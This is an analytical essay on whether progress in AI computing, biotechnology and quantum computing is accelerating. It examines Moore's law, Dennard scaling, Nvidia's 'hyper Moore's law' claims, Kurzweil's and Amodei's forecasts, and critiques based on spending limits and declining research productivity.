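# Hyper Moore's Law: Is Technological Progress in AI, Biotechnology and Quantum Computing Accelerating?

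## Moore's law and the difference between fast and accelerating growth

"Hyper Moore's law" means very fast growth in the performance of the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who in November 2024 spoke of hoping to "double or triple performance every year at scale" for ten years, according to SemiWiki. Others have since widened it into the claim that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing amplify one another, so that technology as a whole advances ever faster.

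Huang's hope is about how fast something grows, while the wider claim is that progress is accelerating. A quantity can grow very fast for decades without accelerating.

### What Moore observed

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, chiefly transistors, the switches from which engineers build computers. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them. But a more complicated chip is more likely to be defective, so beyond some point adding components raises the cost of each one.

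Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

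The forecast held up well. Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", by which he meant that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and isolation. Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

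People now call the slower, revised version Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years with minimal rise in cost. The Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated it as a schedule they had to meet. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that progress began to fall behind around 2000, and that by 2018 real chips lagged the prediction by a factor of roughly 15.

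### How smaller transistors became faster computers

Transistor count and speed are different measures, but they rose together for about three decades because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. Robert Dennard and a team at IBM worked out the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). If engineers divide both the voltage and every length in a transistor by some factor κ (kappa), each circuit takes up 1/κ² of the area, switches κ times faster and uses 1/κ² of the power. Since area and power shrink by the same amount, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

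The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets this out as a product of four terms:

power per unit area = (gates per unit area) × (capacitance per gate) × (clock rate) × (voltage)²

Gates are the small groups of transistors that carry out logic, capacitance is the charge a gate has to move for each volt, and the clock rate is how often the gates can switch. Under Dennard's rule, the four terms change by κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ², which multiply to 1. A typical generation of chips had a κ of 1.4, so a new chip had twice as many gates, each running 1.4 times faster, and needed no more power or cooling than the one before.

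If the voltage stays constant while the other terms change as before, the product is κ² and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. The industry held supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density rose even in later years, when voltages fell. Dennard and colleagues had already noted a more fundamental problem in 1974. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and shrinking it does not make the cut-off any sharper. As designers lowered the voltages, the leakage grew, until they could not lower them much further.

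Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 (Rieber, 2014, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*), but the number of transistors per chip kept rising. According to Hennessy and Patterson, Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and effectively ended in 2012. Chip makers used the extra transistors to add more processor cores, which help only with work that programmers can split into parts that run at the same time.

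AI is work of that kind, since most of it is multiplying large grids of numbers. It therefore runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores that Nvidia and others first built for computer games. GPUs have improved greatly, but with drawbacks that the gains from Dennard scaling did not have. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that better GPUs have generally also used more energy and cost more.

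### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, which also makes its doubling time constant. A quantity that doubles every T years multiplies by 2^(1/T) each year, so for Moore's law, with T = 2, the yearly factor is about 1.41. A yearly factor of g gives a doubling time of log 2 / log g years.

| Growth | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth over ten years |
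|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 years | 1.41 | 32 times |
| Moore's law as often misquoted | 18 months | 1.59 | about 102 times |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 2 | 1,024 times |
| Tripling every year | about 7.6 months | 3 | 59,049 times |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound into large ones. If a quantity doubles or triples every year, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 58 after ten years. The 18-month version of Moore's law, which Gray (1999) used in *What Next?*, gives three times as much growth over a decade as the version Moore published.

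Gray also observed that each doubling period adds as much computing as all of history before it. This is true at any constant doubling time, and it probably explains why exponential growth so often feels like acceleration. The amount added each year keeps rising even though the percentage growth stays the same.

A logarithmic chart removes the illusion because its vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, so anything that multiplies by a constant factor each year makes a straight line. A quantity that follows Moore's law grows tenfold about every 6.6 years, one that doubles yearly does so about every 3.3 years, and one that triples yearly about every 2.1 years. All three make straight lines, so "hyper", as Huang used it, means a steeper exponential.

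Growth is super-exponential when its yearly factor rises, so that the doubling time shrinks and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After ten years the quantity has grown about 96 times, which is three times what Moore's law gives but less than a tenth of what steady yearly doubling gives. Accelerating growth can therefore trail fast, steady growth for years before overtaking it. The doubling times in this example add up to only 20 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 20. No physical quantity can do that, so a real trend of this shape has to break down before then. Other super-exponential curves never reach infinity in a finite time.

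In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined record performances in data storage, data transmission and calculation, along with their costs. Five of their six series went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant exponential, and doubling times had shrunk. But one exponential followed by a steeper one fitted the data about as well as a smooth upward bend, and they could not determine which was right. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts, because a single change of rate means that growth sped up once and then continued at its new pace, whereas a continuing bend means that it should speed up again.

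Growth can also slow. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. *Technological forecasting*, a page on the Alignment Forum, warns that an exponential is indistinguishable from the early part of such a curve. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore good evidence that growth has been exponential, but weaker evidence that it will remain so over the next decade.

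### How the three fields measure progress

Engineers rate AI chips by how many floating-point operations they can perform per second (FLOP/s). These operations are basic arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number, from 64 (FP64) down to 4 (FP4). Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and AI tolerates them far better than much scientific computing does, so a FLOP/s figure means little without its precision. It also matters whether the chip is used for training, which builds an AI model from data, or inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Price-performance is the computing performance a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation.

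The best-known measure of progress in biotechnology is the cost of sequencing a genome, which means reading the DNA of one organism. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates this cost for a human-sized genome from the costs of the sequencing centres it funds. The estimate covers labour, chemicals and machines, but leaves out most of the work of interpreting the result.

A qubit is a quantum computer's counterpart to a bit. A physical qubit is a single error-prone device, and a logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from many physical ones. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* explains that error correction helps only when the physical qubits' error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit worse. Google's researchers got below the threshold with their Willow chip. Google's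 *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* reports that the error rate halved each time they enlarged the grid of qubits, from 3×3 to 5×5 to 7×7. The number of physical qubits is therefore a poor guide to what a machine can do.

### What people mistake for acceleration

People often mistake a higher constant growth rate for accelerating growth. In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, Nvidia's chief technology officer says that exponential growth "now is actually accelerated". He says AI models used to need twice the performance every other year, then began doubling in size every three months, which he equates with 10 or 16 times a year. (Doubling every three months gives 16 times a year; 10 times corresponds to doubling every 3.6 months.) Growth did accelerate during the change from the old rate to the new one, but on Kagan's numbers the rate has been constant since then.

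Huang's law is the observation that Nvidia's graphics processors improve faster than Moore's law. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, as saying that performance on an important class of AI calculations rose 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020. That is growth of about 2.2 times a year, or a doubling every 11 months. This growth is fast, but the start and end points alone don't show whether the rate was rising in between.

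One-time jumps can also be mistaken for acceleration, and genome sequencing is the classic example. In NHGRI's data, the cost per genome began falling much faster than a Moore's law pace in January 2008, after the sequencing centres had switched to a new generation of machines. If costs in a field halve every two years and a new method then cuts them tenfold overnight, they fall about 14-fold that year and then return to falling 1.41-fold a year. The saving is permanent, but anyone who fits a trend across the switch will project a pace that the field cannot sustain. Jumps would amount to acceleration only if they kept getting larger or more frequent.

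Sometimes the thing being measured changes. Popular versions of Huang's law compare older chips at 16-bit precision with newer ones at 4-bit precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that mixing precisions this way gives a rate of progress nearly double their own estimate. They think it implausible that such gains could continue, and this seems right, since only four bits are left to cut.

The meaning of "Moore's law" has drifted in the same way. Intel's definition counts transistors, while NHGRI describes the law as a doubling of "compute power". In 2026, Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that Moore's law "has largely slowed because Dennard scaling has slowed", which makes most sense if the law is about performance. The choice of definition mattered little while Dennard scaling lasted, but now it can determine whether progress appears to have slowed.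 Rieber found in 2014 that clock speed had stalled and memory per dollar was improving more slowly, yet computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Huang's "at scale" changes the measure again, because a whole system also gets faster when its owner buys more chips.

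## The case that progress is compounding across fields

Huang spoke of a hyper Moore's law in No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on AI Chip Design, Scaling Data Centers* (2024), a podcast episode of 7 November. A host asked him what big bets remained for the next ten years and whether engineers were running into limits. Huang answered that Nvidia hoped to double or triple performance every year "at scale, not at chip", and to cut cost and energy by the same factor, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024). Wallstreetcn's summary omits the word "hope" and presents the growth as a prediction.

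The cost requirement makes this much more ambitious than it sounds. Buying more chips isn't enough, because twice as many chips cost twice as much. If cost has to halve every year, each calculation would cost about a thousandth of today's price after ten years.

All of this concerns AI computing. The wider claim, which takes in biotechnology and quantum computing, has different authors and rests on different arguments.

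### How Nvidia hopes to keep doubling

Huang told the podcast's hosts that Moore's law had rested on two techniques, Dennard scaling and Carver Mead's methods for designing chips with very many transistors. He thinks both have stopped delivering gains. The replacement is co-design, which requires a company to control both hardware and software so that its engineers can repeatedly change each to suit the other.

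Lower precision is the clearest example. Huang described a move from 64-bit numbers to 32, 16, 8 and then 4 bits. Chip designers can't do this alone, because a 4-bit circuit is useless until someone finds a way to run AI models at such low precision without ruining their answers.

Better software can also speed up chips that customers already own. Huang said that in about a year Nvidia had made its Hopper chips five times faster at running Llama, Meta's AI model, without changing the model. In March 2026, Huang described a similar update in a keynote, which appears in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). It took the same machines from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.)

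Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep passing data to one another. Nvidia therefore bought the networking company Mellanox and began moving some of the calculation into the network itself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Huang explained why faster chips are not enough by citing Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

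Here p is the share of the time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If calculation takes half the time and becomes a million times faster, the whole job becomes only twice as fast. Nvidia therefore has to improve the memory, switches, cabling and cooling too. According to Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Nvidia has an internal rule that no new generation should change more than one or two chips, but its engineers designed six for the Vera Rubin system.

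The last ingredient is the size of the data centre. Huang sees no physical law that would stop one from growing to a million chips, and he wants speed to grow faster than the number of machines. In his example, a customer adds 10,000 computers and wants the work to go a million times faster, so co-design has to make each computer's contribution 100 times greater. Nvidia now releases data-centre products every year instead of every two years, according to a press report that Nenni reposted as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Predicts ‘Hyper Moore’s Law’ Pace for AI*.

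Larger clusters differ from the other mechanisms because they raise performance at scale but do not reduce the cost of each calculation unless the rest of the engineering works.

### Where the earlier gains came from

Huang first spoke of a "new law" at an Nvidia conference in 2018. He said Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years (about 1.9 times a year), compared with ten times under Moore's law (about 1.6 times a year). The comparison was based on simulating the movement of molecules, not on AI. As The Chip Letter recounts, Tekla Perry of *IEEE Spectrum* named it "Huang's law" in a report on the speech. Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* took up the name in 2020 but applied it to AI chips.

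Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a 2023 talk that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at AI inference had increased 1,000-fold in a decade (summarised in Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia blog). He attributed the increase to four changes whose effects multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 times | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% |
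| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% |

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. Circuits for shorter numbers need fewer transistors, so designers can fit more circuits on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory.

The second came from using larger instructions. Every instruction takes some time and energy before any arithmetic happens. In 2012, the largest instruction on Nvidia's chips performed one multiplication and one addition. Later chips had instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which spread this overhead over far more arithmetic.

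Sparsity means skipping calculations that barely affect the result, such as multiplying by zero. Smaller transistors, the kind of progress Moore's law describes, contributed only a factor of 2.5, even though Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre manufacturing process.

This is the best evidence for the narrow claim. A quantity that grows a thousandfold in ten years doubles about every year, the lower end of what Huang hoped for, and Nvidia achieved this on one chip, without counting larger clusters. (The Chip Letter dates the same gain to the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, or a little under 1.9 times a year.) The gain also shows that computing can improve quickly after transistors stop providing most of the improvement.

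But Dally's breakdown closely resembles Moore's from 1975. Moore, too, found that cleverness had contributed more than anything else, and he concluded that designers had little more to gain from it. The gains from shorter numbers are also running out. Dally is more optimistic than Moore was, and expects further gains from simpler numbers, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication.

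### Huang's figures have grown too

Huang has given several figures for progress since then, and they have tended to get larger. In an interview that Futu News published in translation, he said computing performance had risen 100,000-fold in a decade. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026, he gave a figure of a million, compared with about 100 for Moore's law. A video in that month's keynote ended with "40 million times more compute in just ten years".

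At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Huang returned to his millionfold figure, saying that AI performance had improved by that much in ten years through co-design and that Nvidia would keep up the pace, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *輝達GTC大戲登場 黃仁勳：現正處於新工業革命開端 所有人獲利能力將提升*.

| Statement | Gain | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference speech, 2018 | 25 times | 5 years | 1.9 |
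| No Priors, 2024 (a hope) | 1,024 to 59,049 times | next 10 years | 2 to 3 |
| Interview in Futu News | 100,000 times | 10 years | 3.2 |
| Lex Fridman Podcast and Berlin, 2026 | 1 million times | 10 years | 4.0 |
| Keynote video, 2026 | 40 million times | 10 years | 5.8 |

This table can't show that progress is accelerating, because its rows measure different things. The first row covers one kind of scientific simulation and the second covers whole AI systems. Huang didn't define the measure behind the millionfold figure. If that figure is right, AI computing has already been growing fourfold a year, faster than the rate Huang hopes for over the next decade.

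The 40-million figure is especially hard to interpret. The video gives 170 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for Nvidia's first AI computer in 2016, which had 8 GPUs, and 3.6 exaflops for a Vera Rubin rack, which has 72. The rack is only about 21,000 times as fast, and part of that increase comes from having more GPUs. Either the 40-million figure covers a much bigger installation or it measures something other than operations per second.

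Huang's figure of 100 for Moore's law matches the often misquoted 18-month version, which makes Nvidia's lead look smaller than it otherwise would.

Huang increasingly talks about tokens instead of operations. In the March keynote, he said that Moore's law would have produced a gain of about 1.5 times from Hopper to the next generation, Grace Blackwell, and that Nvidia had delivered 35 times as many tokens per watt. He said the analyst firm SemiAnalysis put the gain at 50 times. But his charts show the 35-fold gain at one level of service, where users pay for fast answers from large models, and different gains at other levels.

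Huang also says that the cost of a token is falling tenfold every year. Customers probably care more about this cost than about operations per second, but it depends on the AI models and software as well as the computer.

In the same keynote, Huang estimated that demand for computing had grown a millionfold in only two years, which is separate from the millionfold figure for performance. He multiplied a 10,000-fold rise in the computing each task needs by a 100-fold rise in use. He called this "the feeling that we all have", and it is better treated as an impression than as a measurement.

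### From AI chips to all of technology

In *Hyper Moore's Law* (2025), the futurist Mark van Rijmenam applies Huang's phrase to technology in general. He starts from Huang's yearly doubling or tripling and argues that cheaper AI leads to progress in other fields. His reasoning is that once small companies and poorly funded laboratories can afford powerful AI, more people can invent things, and their inventions build on one another. He concludes that advances in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing are "interconnected forces amplifying one another".

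The evidence in the essay is mostly about AI getting cheaper. Van Rijmenam writes that processing a billion tokens cost $36,000 in 2022 and $250 at the end of 2024, a fall of more than 99 percent. Van Rijmenam uses these figures to support a claim that the cost of *training* models fell by 99 percent in 18 months, but the price of using a model can fall steeply while the cost of building the best ones keeps rising.

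The essay contains no growth rates for biotechnology or quantum computing. Van Rijmenam mentions gene editing, personalised medicine and simulating molecules on quantum computers, and says that these fields are accelerating "thanks partly to AI". On this account, AI helps the other two fields, and quantum computing may help drug discovery. The essay has no example of biotechnology or quantum computing improving AI. If they don't improve it, AI could still speed up both fields a great deal, but the three would not be amplifying one another.

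Huang also predicted, in a conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that within five or ten years "Things that take ten years are going to take one" and year-long tasks will take a month, according to Zee News' *Why Nvidia chief Jensen Huang is not ready to retire?*. This implies that work in general, not just computing, will go ten or twelve times faster.

### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

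Van Rijmenam's idea is much older than the phrase "hyper Moore's law". Its best-known source is *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a 2001 essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued that each stage of technology provides the tools to build the next, so progress accelerates. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate.

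Kurzweil claimed that the computing power a fixed sum buys had grown super-exponentially, doubling about every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by its end. Moore's law covered only the latest part of this trend. Before integrated circuits, engineers built calculating machines from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Each technology followed an S-curve, and when one flattened out, another took over. Kurzweil therefore expected a sixth technology to prevent a slowdown when Moore's law ended.

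The essay includes a simple mathematical model. Suppose that computing power is proportional to what people know, W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Then

dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant, and growth is exponential. Kurzweil then adds that society spends more and more on computing as it becomes more useful. If that spending also grows exponentially, at a rate a, the equation becomes

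dW/dt = k e^(at) W

Growth in the model is now super-exponential, although it never reaches infinity in a finite time. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. The acceleration comes entirely from rising spending and lasts only as long as spending keeps growing exponentially. The model also assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make as knowledge accumulates.

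The long-run data of Nagy and colleagues give the historical trend better support. But Kurzweil's forecast depends on continuous acceleration, and a single change of pace fits those data about as well.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the argument to other fields and described genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as overlapping revolutions. He used "robotics" mainly to mean AI. He included genetics because, in his view, it had become an information technology. On this view, once researchers can read and edit DNA as data, biology can improve at the pace of computing.

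### Diamandis and Kotler on converging technologies

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, and the writer Steven Kotler came closest to today's version of the claim in *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020), published four years before Huang's podcast. They argue that technologies that used to accelerate separately have begun to converge. For example, they say drug development is speeding up because AI and quantum computing are adding to biotechnology's own exponential progress. Van Rijmenam names the same three fields.

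Diamandis and Kotler's most detailed example is the flying car. A small electric aircraft that carries passengers across a city needs light materials, good batteries, many small motors and software that can adjust all the motors at once. None would have been enough alone, and several became good enough at around the same time. Diamandis and Kotler pointed to Uber's plan to launch an air taxi service in 2023, but Uber agreed to sell the project before the end of 2020. The engineering argument may still be right, since other companies went on developing such aircraft. But certification, landing sites and financing did not improve exponentially along with the batteries, and the example shows that technologies can converge without the product arriving on schedule.

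Diamandis and Kotler also list forces that they think speed up the acceleration itself, including more available capital, time saved by technology, better communication and longer lives. These are plausible reasons for faster progress, but several could just as well produce a one-time rise in the rate.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most careful argument for one part of the wider claim. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. It would have to run the whole research process, including designing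 experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out, rather than only analyse data.

The argument starts with biology, where Amodei thinks a small number of broad discoveries drive much of the progress, perhaps one major discovery a year. Examples are cheap genome sequencing, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. Small groups of scientists made many of these discoveries, and often the same people made several. To Amodei, this suggests that progress depends heavily on talent, not only on money or equipment.

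Some of the discoveries could also have come much sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised it could be used for general gene editing. If discoveries take decades because too few people are looking for them, millions of capable AI researchers could make them sooner. Amodei guesses they could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

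Amodei also explains why the speed-up would not be a thousandfold. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some questions lack the necessary data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Clinical trials, regulation and people's habits slow the use of new treatments, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. Amodei expects AI to work around some of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but not to remove them. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world within days and the idea that these obstacles would keep progress about as slow as before.

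Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can do the work of a top scientist, so a lack of dramatic results from weaker systems doesn't refute it. At its simplest, a tenfold speed-up for five or ten years is a jump to a higher rate. Biology would advance enormously, but the forecast doesn't require progress to keep accelerating after the jump, or biology to improve AI in return. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that the fields amplify one another.

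### Official versions

The World Economic Forum published its *Technology Convergence Report* with the consultancy Capgemini in June 2025. It covers eight fields, including AI, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and describes progress in three stages. Inventors combine technologies, the combinations reshape industries, and wider adoption then lowers costs and encourages further adoption. The Forum calls this last stage compounding. It is mostly an economic effect, since costs can fall because more people buy a product, even if the underlying science advances no faster.

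The US Department of Energy says it aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. President Trump launched this effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025, and told the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform for AI-driven research. The order's priorities include biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors.

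Doubling in ten years means growing about 7 percent a year. That would be a major achievement for a national research system, but it is far below Amodei's tenfold speed-up, and further still below Huang's tripling every year. People who speak of "exponential progress" can mean any of these rates.

### Who sells what they forecast

Most of these proponents earn money from the future they describe. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion in 2022 to $216 billion, according to WTOP News' *Nvidia CEO heralds ‘inference inflection’ as next phase of AI boom* (2026). In the March 2026 keynote, Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion of demand for Nvidia's newest systems through 2027. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026) notes that the conferences where Huang gives such figures also serve to "drum up business". A forecast of yearly doubling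 could tempt customers to wait for the next machine, but Huang argues that data centres have limited power, so an owner who upgrades sooner sells more tokens from the same electricity.

Amodei's company sells AI models, and he acknowledges in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the technology. Van Rijmenam sells keynote speeches and advice. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University, which sells courses on exponential technologies to executives. Kurzweil later joined Google, in 2012, and Diamandis also invests in technology companies. Capgemini sells consulting on the technologies in its report with the Forum.

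These interests matter more when a claim is hard to check. Outsiders can compare Dally's factors with the specifications of Nvidia's chips, but nobody can check the claim that the fields are "amplifying one another" in this way until its supporters say how much each field speeds up the others.

### The arguments they share

The different forecasts rest on the idea that better tools build better tools. For example, The Chip Letter reports that Nvidia's Hopper chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by an AI system, and that Nvidia found such circuits to be smaller and faster than those from the best conventional design software. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that by March 2026 every software engineer at the company was working with AI coding assistants. He also expects AI agents to produce new data as they work, which developers can use to train better agents.

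Huang describes a commercial version of the same loop, which he calls a flywheel. More Nvidia chips in use attract more programmers, whose inventions create new markets, which lead to more chips. Moore's law worked similarly: better chips found more buyers, whose money paid for still better chips. So a real feedback loop may produce only ordinary exponential growth. For growth to accelerate, each round of improvement has to make the next one proportionally larger or faster.

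Proponents also argue that every new technology can combine with all the existing ones. Going from 10 technologies to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of possible groups of three from 120 to 1,140. The number of combinations therefore grows much faster than the number of technologies, though most combinations are useless and somebody has to find the good ones. Dally's breakdown shows how powerful a useful combination can be, because the four improvements work together and multiply to 1,000 instead of adding up to 33.

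The last argument is that people who forecast a slowdown have a poor record. Engineers and journalists have been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades. More recently, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that AI developers were running out of data. Huang recalls that the industry panicked, but says developers kept going by using synthetic data, which AI systems generate.

This record is a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who names a date for the end of progress. It supports Huang less clearly, because some of the predicted slowdowns did happen. Clock speeds stalled, Dennard scaling ended, and Huang himself says Moore's law "has run out of steam". Nvidia needs co-design because those forecasts came true. The pessimists didn't foresee that engineers would find other ways to make computers faster, which is Kurzweil's argument about one technology replacing another. Replacements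 have arrived in the past, but that doesn't guarantee that the next one will be ready in time or improve at the same rate.

In 2020 the technology journalist Joel Hruska wrote that Huang's law didn't exist, arguing that it depended on Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that chip makers were using up the easy gains. The Chip Letter answers that smaller transistors account for only a modest part of the improvement and that the trend has now lasted for more than a decade, but it agrees that the easy gains are running out. It proposes a weaker law, under which AI chips continue to improve faster than Moore's law but by less each year.

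## The case that the acceleration is narrow, bought or blocked

Hruska was arguing about chips. The more serious critics of the wider claim mostly accept that AI computing has grown very fast but dispute what follows from it. Some say the growth is confined to one field and comes largely from companies spending more. Others say discoveries keep getting harder to make, or that new technology takes decades to change how people live and work.

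### Growth that money can buy

A company can double its computing power by buying chips that are twice as fast or by buying twice as many. Moore's law was about better chips with cheaper transistors. AI companies have bought better chips and many more of them, and several groups of researchers have tried to separate the two effects. Del Sozzo, Fleming, Kenneth Flamm and Neil Thompson studied individual Nvidia GPUs, while Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim studied the largest AI supercomputers. The research group Epoch AI has divided the growth in computing used to train leading AI models into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* compares their results, which show that the computing power of whole systems has grown much faster than that of the chips inside them.

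This kind of growth has a limit, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long. If spending on AI computing started at 1 percent of an economy and doubled every year, while the economy grew by 3 percent a year, the spending would exceed the whole economy after seven years.

Part of the recent growth may also depend on conditions that AI companies can exploit only once. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the spread of AI to that of the World Wide Web, which grew quickly because many people already had computers and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Factories could easily switch to AI chips, and the internet held a vast amount of text for training. AI developers could draw on all of this at once, but the essay predicts that some of these advantages will run out.

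Meanwhile, shrinking transistors no longer makes computing cheaper as reliably as it once did. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that each unit of chip area now costs more to manufacture, and that further shrinking brings almost no additional savings in cost or energy. On this view, "hyper Moore's law" describes an investment boom in one kind of machine, along with some excellent engineering, and projecting the trend onto biotechnology would be a mistake because nobody is increasing budgets there at a comparable rate.

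Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, thinks the boom has barely started. His main evidence in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) is a trillionfold rise since 2010 in the number of operations used to train a leading model. This doesn't answer the critics, because the rise comes from bigger budgets as well as better chips.

A better reply from proponents is that rising sales paid for Moore's law too, and that Kurzweil deliberately included rising spending in his model as part of how technology advances. A biologist with a thousand times more computing can do more, whether the chips improved or someone bought more of them. And because so many fields use computing, fast growth there should matter more than equally fast growth in, say, batteries. This seems right, but growth that depends on investors' confidence can stop soon after they lose it,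 so past growth is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that progress is becoming more expensive comes from four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

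Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To estimate the effective number of researchers, the economists divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, so a pay rise for scientists doesn't count as more research.

Moore's law suits this method well because its growth rate stayed roughly constant for decades, so any rise in the number of researchers means a fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore producing about an eighteenth as much percentage growth, a fall of nearly 7 percent a year. Over the roughly 21 doublings in that period, this implies that each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the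 one before.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat) and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It declined in more than 85 percent of the individual companies they studied, and for the US economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years. In drug development, a trend known as Eroom's law describes how each research dollar produced fewer and fewer new drugs.

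A field can keep growing if it keeps hiring, which is how the chip industry kept doubling density throughout the period. But even steady exponential growth needed a steadily growing workforce. To accelerate, a field would have to add researchers faster than its ideas get harder to find, and the number of people who could become researchers is limited.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. Research productivity has risen greatly if it is measured instead by the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip. Over 21 or 22 doublings, the number of transistors on a chip grows about three-million-fold, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one now adds well over 100,000 times as many a year as in the early 1970s. Neither measure is wrong, but claims of exponential or accelerating progress are about percentage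 growth, so the benchmark Bloom and colleagues use is the relevant one for judging them.

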